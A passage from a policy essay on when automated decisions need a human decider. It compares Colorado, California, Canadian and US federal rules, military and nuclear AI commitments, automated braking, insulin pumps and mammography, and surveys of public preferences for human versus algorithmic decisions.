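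When California's rules apply, a business must let people opt out of the automated decision in favour of another process, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it. The business can usually choose which to offer, though only the opt-out protects an applicant before a refusal. It may not have to offer either for some hiring and admissions decisions, if the software only assesses people's ability to perform and does not unlawfully discriminate.

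### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, sorts systems into four levels by their score on the board's questionnaire instead of listing domains. It applies to federal departments, which must complete the questionnaire before they put a system into use. A score of up to 25% of the maximum is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

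At levels I and II, software may make decisions without human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must be involved at defined points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. The threshold for requiring a prior human decision is therefore half of the maximum score, where the directive's impact rating changes from moderate to high.

The scoring can place a system on the wrong side of that threshold. Questions about impact carry only 52 of the 169 points, so a system that scored all 52 and nothing else would reach only 31%, which is level II. It would need roughly another 33 points, from questions on subjects such as its data and algorithm, before a person had to decide. A very simple system with clean data could in principle end people's only income without an official reading their files, while a complicated system with less serious effects could require an official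 to decide every case.

Good safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available marks for measures such as consultation and testing, the tool reduces the system's score by 15%. A system that scores 95 points (56%, level III) would drop to about 81 points (48%, level II), and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision.

A reasonable argument for the deduction is that if testing reduces the software's errors, a human decision prevents fewer mistakes and may no longer be worth requiring. But a department earns marks for what it did to reduce risk, and it can consult widely about a system that still makes more mistakes than its officials. The deduction would be easier to defend if it depended on measured error rates.

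Scoring whole systems still has an advantage over Colorado's approach. Before it refuses anyone, the department must consider whether a person must be involved, and people benefit from the result without having to complain. But as with any category threshold, someone for whom an ordinary refusal would be disastrous gets no extra protection.

### Rules for refusing medical care

Legislators can avoid both lists and scores by naming one decision. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying health care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is necessary, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law also forbids an insurer's software from relying solely on data about a group. Together,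 these requirements come close to Binns's idea of individual justice.

A patient covered by this law does not have to request a human review or show that a refusal was significant. The requirement applies equally to a cheap scan and a heart operation. It works partly because medicine already has licensed professionals who are trained and legally responsible for making the judgment, while no equivalent licence exists for deciding who gets a loan.

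Later state laws differ in how much they let software contribute. Nebraska forbids an algorithm from being the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary. Texas bars automated systems from making such refusals even in part, while Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally and exercise independent judgment. A doctor who gives real but limited thought to a program's recommendation might satisfy Nebraska's rule but raise doubts under the other two. Colorado's HB 26-1139, which covers AI in health insurance coverage decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

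These laws cover only the decisions they name. A law on medical necessity may not apply when an insurer's software refuses a treatment because the policy excludes it or the patient's cover has lapsed. Legislators would also need a new law for each additional kind of decision they wanted to cover, as with SB 947, a California bill on discipline and dismissal at work.

### Federal "high-impact" AI

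The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum for federal agencies, M-25-21, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. "Principal basis" is a harder test to meet than Colorado's "materially influence", because an output can affect a decision without being one of the main reasons for it.

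The memorandum also lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits and access to public housing. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum requirements for these systems, such as testing before use, an impact assessment and suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system.

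The memorandum replaced one from March 2024 that directed agencies to let people opt out of some AI-assisted decisions in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. The current version keeps human review after the decision but drops the general opt-out. Like Colorado's new act, it moved away from protecting people before a decision is made, though the laws governing particular benefits may still require federal agencies to provide that protection.

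### One refused housing benefit

Dana, a warehouse worker, applies for a rent subsidy of $600 a month. Software processes her payroll records, predicts that her overtime will continue, and rejects her application because her income would then be too high. But the overtime was only for one busy season, which has ended. An official could have learned this in a five-minute phone call with her.

In Colorado, the refusal seems to qualify as a consequential decision, because public benefits are on the list and the software made the decision. Whether the act applies depends first on who counts as a "deployer", which it defines as "a person doing business in Colorado". A private company that runs the programme fits that definition, but a county housing department might argue that it does not do business. The act includes government services, which suggests that legislators expected it to cover some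 public programmes, but it does not settle which agencies must comply.

If the act applies, Dana can be refused before anyone considers her file. The agency could take 30 days to explain the decision and, under the adopted rules, another 45 to complete the review. Even if she asked for the review on the day the explanation arrived, she could wait 75 days and miss two or three months of subsidy. She would also have to show the reviewer that her overtime had ended, because her payroll data were accurate and she has no right to correct the prediction drawn from them.

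Whether she gets a review depends on what is commercially reasonable. Under the August draft, she could have argued that losing the subsidy was a severe and irreversible denial of housing. The agency could have replied that it had denied her money rather than housing, and could pay her later. That reply would be much weaker if she were about to be evicted. If she already received the subsidy and had nothing else to live on, *Goldberg v. Kelly* might require a hearing before the agency stopped it, whatever Colorado's act allowed.

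Provinces and cities run most rental assistance in Canada, so the federal directive would usually not apply. If a federal department ran Dana's programme, whether a person decided her case would depend on the score the department's system had received before she applied, not on her need for the money or the mistake about her overtime.

| | Colorado | Canada, level II | Canada, level III |
|---|---|---|---|
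| Must a person decide before Dana is refused? | No | No | Yes |
| What brings the rule into play? | A public benefit, if the agency is a deployer | The system's score | The system's score |
| What can she do after a refusal? | Request human review, where commercially reasonable | Use the programme's existing appeals | Use the programme's existing appeals |

With the system that scored 95 points, an official would have to make the final decision and might notice that Dana's overtime was seasonal. If the department then earned the deduction for good safeguards, the software could refuse her without an official's involvement. The directive would still require the department to explain the decision and tell her about any way to challenge it, but it would not give her a new right to human review.

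If the software had instead refused Dana because it flagged her for possibly hiding income, Colorado's exclusion for fraud prevention might have removed her right to a review, even though an accusation of fraud would give her a stronger reason to want a person to look at the evidence. Canada's directive has no such exclusion for benefit fraud, so the department would still have to follow the requirements for its system's level.

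## Do the highest stakes always call for a person?

Institutions reserve some grave decisions for people however accurate a machine might be, but they let machines make others that can be just as deadly. Many cars now brake by themselves, and some people with diabetes wear pumps that adjust their insulin while they sleep. These examples don't fit the common assumption behind Canada's four levels, that the need for a person rises with the stakes.

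### Launching a nuclear weapon

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries. Neither leader made the agreement depend on how well a computer might perform, which nobody could measure because there is no record of past nuclear exchanges to test a computer on.

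The promise covers only the final decision. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may have to choose from a list of responses drawn up by an algorithm. A person would still decide, but would depend on machines to know what was happening and how to respond. In 1983, human judgment mattered at the warning stage, when a computer reported five incoming American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more.

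The UN General Assembly tried to cover those earlier steps in its 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. According to a United Nations summary, the resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and it passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

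The American and Chinese promise seemed to widen in November 2026, when President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. In the same interview he also used the much broader phrase "any military decisions". "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who signed a plan a week before an operation would count as involved in it.

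Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches on its own but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

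### Judging a case

In December 2022, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields*, which bar AI from deciding cases in a judge's place however far the technology advances. Judges may consult AI output or decline to use it, and they remain responsible for the judgment.

Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act similarly says that software may support judges, but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A recital guides interpretation but does not itself prohibit anything. The Act's binding articles classify software that helps judges research or apply the law as high-risk, so the postponed oversight duties will cover it too.

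Neither text sets a minimum sum or sentence, so even a dispute over a £200 sofa needs a judge. The rule is easier to justify by role-reversibility, or by the need for a judge who answers for the judgment, than by the stakes.

### Using force

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" because they feared that a soldier who pressed a button whenever a computer advised it would count as in control. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require a person who understands the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what it will attack, can intervene in time, and is responsible for the result.

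Governments have negotiated over lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their group of experts preferred the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), a draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if the target's parameters are set in advance. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure it can be shut down in time.

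None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike. A commander could send a drone to destroy tanks within ten square kilometres over the next two hours, and the drone would choose the tanks. The commander's role is closer to that of a head of lending who sets limits and can switch the software off than to that of a loan officer who reads every file.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) went further, calling for explicit bans on weapons that inherently lack human control and on those that target people. The experts' final report in September 2026 still required human control and judgment, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The report no longer refers to predictability,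 reliability, explainability or traceability, although a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little control over it.

On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to draw up a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed going straight to negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported binding rules, including 70 of the treaty's members, a majority. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

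The states that resist binding rules do not openly argue for weapons without human control. Russia, which considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, told a preparatory meeting that human control is important but each state should choose its form, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey also opposes a binding instrument, and a United Nations transcript records its view that control need not be constant and direct at every phase of a weapon's use. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the United States prefers national guidelines and wanted flexibility over how people exercise their judgment. The chair of the talks told Reuters, in an interview that ThePrint carried, that other governments want new rules because humanitarian law places obligations on states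 and individuals, not machines.

Russia also argued that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce the harm they do, which is the argument from accuracy again. If a drone could tell a soldier from a farmer more reliably than a frightened conscript can, more farmers would die if we insisted on the conscript. But outsiders would need to trace what the drone did and why before they could believe the claim, and the final report left out traceability, among other things.

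On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026). This principle is easy to apply to courts and armies. It is harder to apply to "life", because a car that brakes for a child is also making a decision about life. The car meets the principle if oversight means that people test the brakes, answer for them and can order a recall. But if a person must consider each case, the principle would forbid a device that saves lives, which the pope probably did not intend.

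### Decisions that machines already make

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American road safety regulator, compared the crash records of cars with and without it in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025). The system reduced crashes in which a car hits the one in front by 46% in models from 2015–17 and by 52% in those from 2021–23. The reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists was much smaller, at about 9%. The system brakes because the driver hasn't, so making it wait for the driver's permission would defeat its purpose.

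A driverless taxi makes every driving decision, including many that a person would have had time to make. Remote workers can advise a Waymo car when it needs help, but the software still does the driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo's staff carried out the study, although it relied on crash reports that companies must file with the government. It was too small to compare deaths alone, because at the American rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been expected to be involved in fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles.

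Too much insulin can kill a person within hours, and too little can kill within days. Automated delivery systems read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust the dose from an insulin pump. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown and colleagues gave such a system to 112 people and an ordinary pump and sensor to 56 others. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, though one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin. Patients usually still enter meals into the pump before eating, so they make part of the dosing decision.

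Missile defence has a worse record. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005) counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as probable. Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The board found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The crews could have stopped the launches, but they had very little time and little reason to doubt what the screen showed.

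### The second radiologist

Breast screening shows how an institution can reduce human involvement without removing it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, software first scored each image for the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read each lower-risk image, and two read each high-risk one. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

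*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists working with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under ordinary double reading, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings, which means that roughly seven in eight images had one reader instead of two.

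A higher detection rate does not prove that the programme saved more lives, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. The number of cancers found between screenings is a better indicator, since it includes those that radiologists missed. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that one radiologist with the software does at least as well as two without it on most images. It does not support removing the remaining radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every image.

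A missed cancer is as dangerous for a woman with a low score as for one with a high score. The hospital could still skip the second reading of low-scoring images because a second radiologist was less likely to change the result. In the earlier calculation, L was the same for both women, but p − q was smaller for the woman with the low score.

### Why a car may brake but a computer may not convict

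People could die in all of these examples, so something other than the stakes must explain why institutions reserve some decisions for people, leave others to machines, and divide others between the two. Plausible explanations include how much time there is to decide, whether people agree on what counts as success, whether the decision is meant to harm or punish, and who is accountable for it.

| Decision | Time available | Agreed measure of success | Meant to harm or punish? | Who decides now |
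|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Minutes, if under attack | None | Yes | A person |
| Court judgment | Days to months | None | Often | A person |
| Emergency braking | Under a second | Crashes avoided | No | The car |
| Insulin dose | Minutes | Time in target range | No | Pump and patient |
| Missile interception | Seconds | Missiles stopped, friendly aircraft spared | Usually aimed at an object | Software, with a crew supervising |
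| Mammogram | Days | Cancers found, false alarms | No | Radiologists with software |

Lack of time explains why emergency braking is automated, since no person could step in fast enough. It doesn't explain the automated reading of mammograms, which can wait a few days, and it would wrongly suggest automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A president who hears of an incoming attack has only minutes to decide, but governments treat the short time as a danger to human judgment rather than a reason to do without it.

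Triage after a large accident is a harder test. Under START, a method that many American emergency services use, a paramedic spends less than a minute on each casualty, checking breathing, circulation and whether the person can follow a command. Software could apply those rules to good sensor readings. People do the job now largely because somebody has to open airways by hand. If software could rank fifty casualties from wearable sensors before the second ambulance arrived, the shortage of time would be a good reason to start with that ranking, but not to stop a paramedic from changing it after seeing that a sensor had slipped off.

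Engineers can count crashes to check whether a machine errs less than a person, but there is no agreed measure of error for prison sentences or a council's ranking of families for flats. Organ allocation complicates this distinction. Since 2018 Britain has offered many donated livers to the patient with the highest score on a formula that estimates how much longer each patient would live with the transplant than without it. The formula counts only the first five years, so a 30-year-old who might gain 40 years gets no credit for most of them. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia and colleagues, 2024) found that the scheme favoured older patients over younger ones.

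People disagree about how to allocate organs fairly, but few want a doctor to choose the recipient freely. Doctors have favourites too, and in 2012 German investigators found that some had falsified records to move their own patients up the waiting list. Disagreement about fairness is a reason to debate the formula in public and change it, but not necessarily to have a person judge each case.

The clearest difference between the examples is whether the decision is meant to harm or punish someone. Brakes, pumps and screening programmes are meant to protect the people they might fail, while a prison sentence or an attack is meant to hurt. Missile defence is less troubling than other autonomous weapons because an incoming missile has nobody inside it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons reflected this by requiring senior review for other autonomous weapons but not for supervised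 systems that defend bases and ships against such attacks. By this reasoning, a £200 fine has more in common with a prison sentence than with a dose of insulin, even though the insulin is far more dangerous.

But purpose is not the only consideration. The *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), from New York's Task Force on Life and the Law, allowed hospitals in a pandemic with too few ventilators to take one from a patient and give it to another with a better chance of survival. The purpose would not be to punish the first patient, and the guidelines relied on a clinical score that a computer could calculate. They still gave the decision to a triage officer or committee rather than the patient's own doctor, whose loyalty would be divided. Taking away something that is keeping a person alive seems to need a human decision even when the motive is to save someone else. The same is true of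 removing a child from a dangerous home, which is meant to protect the child.

Somebody has to answer for all these decisions, including the automated ones, but what they answer for differs. When a driverless taxi hits a cyclist, the company can answer for how it built and tested the car, and it can pay compensation, even though nobody chose to hit that cyclist. When a patient loses a ventilator, his family will want to know why it was him, and a good average survival rate does little to answer that. In liver allocation, the health service answers for the formula, while a surgeon decides whether to accept a particular liver for a particular patient and has to explain that choice if it goes wrong.

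## Where does the public draw the line, and does accuracy move it?

Governments, courts and hospitals usually choose which decisions to reserve for people without asking the public. Researchers have surveyed the public, mostly by describing a decision and offering a choice between a person and a machine. Some surveys also state how often each would be wrong, which makes them directly relevant to v, the value of being judged by a person regardless of accuracy.

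### Which decisions people want a person to make

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a person or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most involving serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred a person. A brief account of the person's expertise raised that majority by three percentage points, while one of the data behind the algorithm cut it by eleven. When people read both, the majority fell by eight points.

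*Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), an earlier and very preliminary study, found no such majority. Its groups split about equally between a person and an algorithm when they knew nothing about either. The six-country study is better evidence of public opinion because its samples were representative. Both studies found that more people favor an algorithm when they are given a few words about its data. This is a little worrying because a badly designed system can also use a lot of data.

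An average over ten decisions doesn't show the differences between them. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) recruited 777 Americans online for *People can change, and patterns can be broken* and asked each to rate how acceptable human and automated decision-making would be for one of four decisions.

| Decision | Found human decision-making acceptable | Found automated decision-making acceptable |
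|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Medical insurance premium | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Length of a prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

People significantly preferred human decisions for hiring, mortgages and prison terms, but not for insurance. The insurance premium depended on someone's predicted risk of heart disease, and a person who thinks it wrong to charge sick people more may not care whether a human or an automated system calculates the premium.

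Approval was low for both human and automated decisions about prison terms, so people can prefer a human decider without being happy with one. The scenario may have contributed to this, because it had a company decide whether a prisoner got a long or a short sentence. Many people would object to that even if the company's staff were excellent.

Participants gave reasons similar to the scholars'. Some thought only a person could judge an applicant's soft skills, or see that an immigrant or gig worker with a short credit history might still be a good borrower. This is Binns's individual justice, and it would help Amira with her broken wrist. But participants also worried that employees would be prejudiced, in a bad mood or under pressure to meet quotas, and they praised software for its speed and lack of emotion.

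### Stakes or penalties?

Bambauer and Risch, in *Worse Than Human?*, tested whether people are more likely to want a human to make a decision when the stakes are higher. They asked 3,971 Americans to imagine one of four decisions: whether they would win a coffee-shop gift card, get a bank loan, have to pay a disputed traffic fine, or join a clinical trial of a promising treatment for a disease they had. They randomly assigned each participant a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, described both, and then offered a chance to switch.

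Overall, 56% chose a human for the traffic fine, 50% for the clinical trial, 44% for the gift card and 42% for the loan. Bambauer and Risch conclude that people prefer humans more as the stakes rise, though they admit the loan is an exception. The clinical trial doesn't fit well either. Most people would surely lose more by missing a promising treatment than by paying a fine of about $250, yet more participants chose a human for the fine.

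The traffic fine was the only penalty among the four decisions. The driver in the story also had something to argue about, having rolled slowly through a stop sign as most drivers do. In a pilot study, support for a human decision-maker was no higher for a criminal prosecution than for the traffic fine, although the stakes were far higher. The idea that people want a human to decide punishments fits these results at least as well as the idea that they want one when the stakes are high. But the four decisions differ in many other ways, and they are too few to show which idea is right.

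The preference was also easy to shift. When the algorithm was no faster than the human and offered the same terms, 38% of people chose it. This rose to 47% if it was faster, 57% if it offered better terms, such as a bigger gift card, and 66% if both were true. Accuracy also mattered. When one decider had a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74% chose the more accurate one. But the share who chose an error-prone algorithm over an accurate human doubled from 17% to 34% when the algorithm offered better terms.

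### Jobs that people would not give to a better machine

*Worse Than Human?* described error rates only as high, low or unknown. Simon Friis and James Riley went further in a survey of 2,357 American adults, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated samples from a list of 940 occupations, first considering AI as it was and then AI that outperformed people and cost less. They supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

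Friis and Riley infer that most resistance depends on what people think AI can do, and will fade as it improves. They also measured a kind of resistance they expect to last, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits. This belief was strong for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that 12% of the occupations provoked this reaction, including artists, athletes and funeral directors. Participants withheld support for using AI in 42% of the occupations even when they imagined better AI, so they did not consider most of those jobs morally off limits.

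Few of the jobs on that list involve consequential decisions in the legal sense. One exception is fraud examiner, which Friis and Riley place among the jobs that AI may be able to do but that people think it should not. An examiner's findings can lead to an accusation, so this objection again suggests that people are wary of letting machines blame someone.

The percentages are shares of occupations, so they do not mean that 58% of Americans would accept automation in general. The survey's abstract, which *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces, reports 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. That is enough to show a broad pattern but too few to rank one job reliably above another. Asking about whole jobs also combines several concerns. Someone who opposes automating loan officers' jobs may have no objection to a computer assessing Amira's application but worry about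 how the officers would earn a living.

Few people object to software that helps a person decide. Poznań University of Economics and Business reports 94–96% support for AI as an aid to human workers. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) found in *Humans versus machines* that people considered a human working with an algorithm as acceptable as a human alone, and an algorithm alone less acceptable. Most of the public therefore draws the line between decision support and automated decisions, so it matters a lot whether the person in a decision-support system really decides.

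### What people find wrong with an automated decision

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to predict which uses of AI people would reject. They showed each of 589 Americans 12 uses from a list of 100 they had drawn up. Participants ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 to 7.

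Of the 100 uses, letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons was rated least acceptable, with an average of 1.31. About 94% of those who considered it thought it risky, and only 8% saw a benefit to anyone. The five qualities together predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability across all the uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70%, so people's objections seem to involve more than the chance of a bad result.

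For uses by organisations, unnaturalness had the largest weight. A use that everyone found unnatural would score about 2.6 points lower than an otherwise identical use that nobody found unnatural. For reduced accountability, the difference was about one point.

These figures probably overstate how well the five qualities explain people's judgments, because someone who already dislikes a use may attribute every unflattering quality to it. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues measured the qualities separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and gave both groups equal weight. The qualities still predicted a substantial 47% of the variation. They also predict averages much better than individual opinions, because differences between the uses account for only 37% of the variation in individual answers.

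In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people to explain in their own words their views on ten possible uses of AI. The researchers distinguished reasons that weigh benefits against drawbacks from reasons that appeal to a rule, such as a belief that children need a human teacher. People weighed benefits against drawbacks in 91% of their answers about AI that provides IT support. They appealed to rules most often in answers about an AI primary-school teacher (30%), which was also the use they were least willing to see developed.

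Participants also had to name a condition that would change their minds. The most common conditions, in 53% of answers, concerned how well the system worked, followed by its effects on society, such as lost jobs, in 42%. This suggests that many people who refused might change their minds, although some may have named a condition only because they were asked for one. One person would accept an AI interviewer for government benefits if it only read and screened applications and did not make decisions. But screening can also end an application, as at Amira's bank.

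### Correcting mistakes or showing respect

Suppose an employer's software rejects a well-qualified applicant who can appeal to a recruiter. She may value the appeal because it could correct a mistake and get her the job. She may also value it, even if the recruiter turns her down again, because it shows that the employer considers her worth listening to.

Psychologists have offered two explanations for why people value fair procedures. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, trace the first to work by Thibaut and Walker in 1975, which held that people want a fair procedure because it gives them some control over the outcome. They trace the second to Lind and Tyler, who argued that people also learn about their standing in a group from a procedure. Experiments in 1990 supported the second explanation by finding that people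 judged a decision fairer if they had been able to speak, even when they spoke too late to change it.

The two accounts differ on whether a more accurate machine makes appeals less valuable. If the applicant wants an appeal only to correct mistakes, it is worth less to her when the software makes fewer of them, and an employer with very good software could reasonably drop appeals. But better software gives her no reason to want an appeal less if she wants it as a mark of respect. In the earlier formula, the first account concerns (p − q)L, the harm a person prevents, and the second concerns v.

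Many earlier experiments did not vary accuracy, so they could not distinguish between the accounts. People who prefer a human recruiter to software, knowing nothing about either's record, may simply assume the recruiter makes fewer mistakes.

### What job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems' features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

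In some systems, the AI decided alone. In others, it screened applicants and a human chose among those who passed, or it made suggestions and a human decided. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also varied in whether they had a meaningful explanation, an independent audit for bias, an appeal to a human after rejection, and an opt-out that let applicants ask for a human from the start.

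People were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which a human decided after AI suggestions than one in which AI decided alone. The increase was 25.7 points when a human decided after AI screening. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the likelihood by 28.5 points, about as much as involving a human. These figures average over people with different preferences, so they don't show that a typical applicant would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per hundred to have a human decide.

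Wang and colleagues then tested whether people valued each feature more when the system made more mistakes. They used an equivalence test because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real change, so a result of "no significant change" would not have shown that there was none. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval, the range of plausible values, fell within that limit.

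| Feature | Effect on the probability of choosing a system | Change in that effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement (both kinds) | 0.272 | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 | −0.020 to +0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 | −0.016 to +0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 | −0.011 to +0.030 | Yes |
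| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 | −0.009 to +0.032 | Yes |

The appeal is the best test because it should be worth more when there are more mistakes to correct, yet its value hardly changed with the error rate. Each percentage point off the error rate raised the probability of choosing a system by about 0.014. For an appeal to be worth 0.156 at an error rate of 20% purely because it corrects mistakes, applicants would have to expect it to reverse a little over half of all wrongful rejections. By this rough calculation, the same appeal would be worth about 0.08 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and about 0.23 when it wrongly rejected 30%.

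Human involvement failed the test. The best estimate of the change, −0.046, is just inside the limit, but the interval extends to −0.067, so the change could be large enough to matter. The error-correction account predicts that people will want a human more when there are more mistakes, but the advantage of involving a human was 0.285 at an error rate of 10%, 0.289 at 20% and only 0.239 at 30%. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that a human loses value as errors rise, because the change was no longer significant in a different statistical model.

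If the fall is real, it may be due to how the experiment described errors. Each error rate applied to the whole system, including any human who took part. An applicant who reads that humans make the decisions and that 30% of good candidates still miss out has reason to think the humans do not help much.

Applicants also made little distinction between the two kinds of human involvement. They preferred a human who decided after seeing AI suggestions to one who saw only the applicants the AI had passed, but by just 0.030, and the gap did not widen as errors rose. This is surprising because a human who never sees the rejected applicants cannot reverse a mistaken rejection. Either applicants care mainly that a human takes part at some stage, or the short description did not make them think about who would be left out.

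The bias audit came last, perhaps because it gives rejected applicants nothing they can use. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission such an audit. They must also tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but the city's rules do not require them to provide one. Job seekers might reasonably want the law to put the alternative process ahead of the audit.

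These results are strong evidence that people want appeals for more than correcting mistakes, but weaker evidence that they want them as a form of respect, because other explanations also fit. Applicants learned that an appeal was available but not how often appeals succeeded, and they may have doubted that a company with a bad system would handle appeals well. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested.

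Participants may instead have just counted good points. Someone who quickly gives each system a point for every feature listed as "available" will value an appeal equally at every error rate, without thinking about respect. At the study's reported hourly rate, the average payment covers about five minutes, in which participants made eight choices and rated sixteen systems. Excluding the fastest and least attentive participants barely changed the results, but even attentive people may use shortcuts when they compare two columns of six features.

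### When performance counts for more

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, reached a result more favourable to machines. They ran a conjoint experiment with about 9,000 Americans, who judged decisions about other people. Half of the scenarios were about whether to jail defendants before trial, and half were about bank loans.

Participants compared ten pairs of decision-makers. Some compared two humans, some two algorithms, and some one of each. They saw how often each decision-maker's mistakes led to a crime or an unpaid loan, and how often it wrongly jailed white people and people from minorities or wrongly refused them loans.

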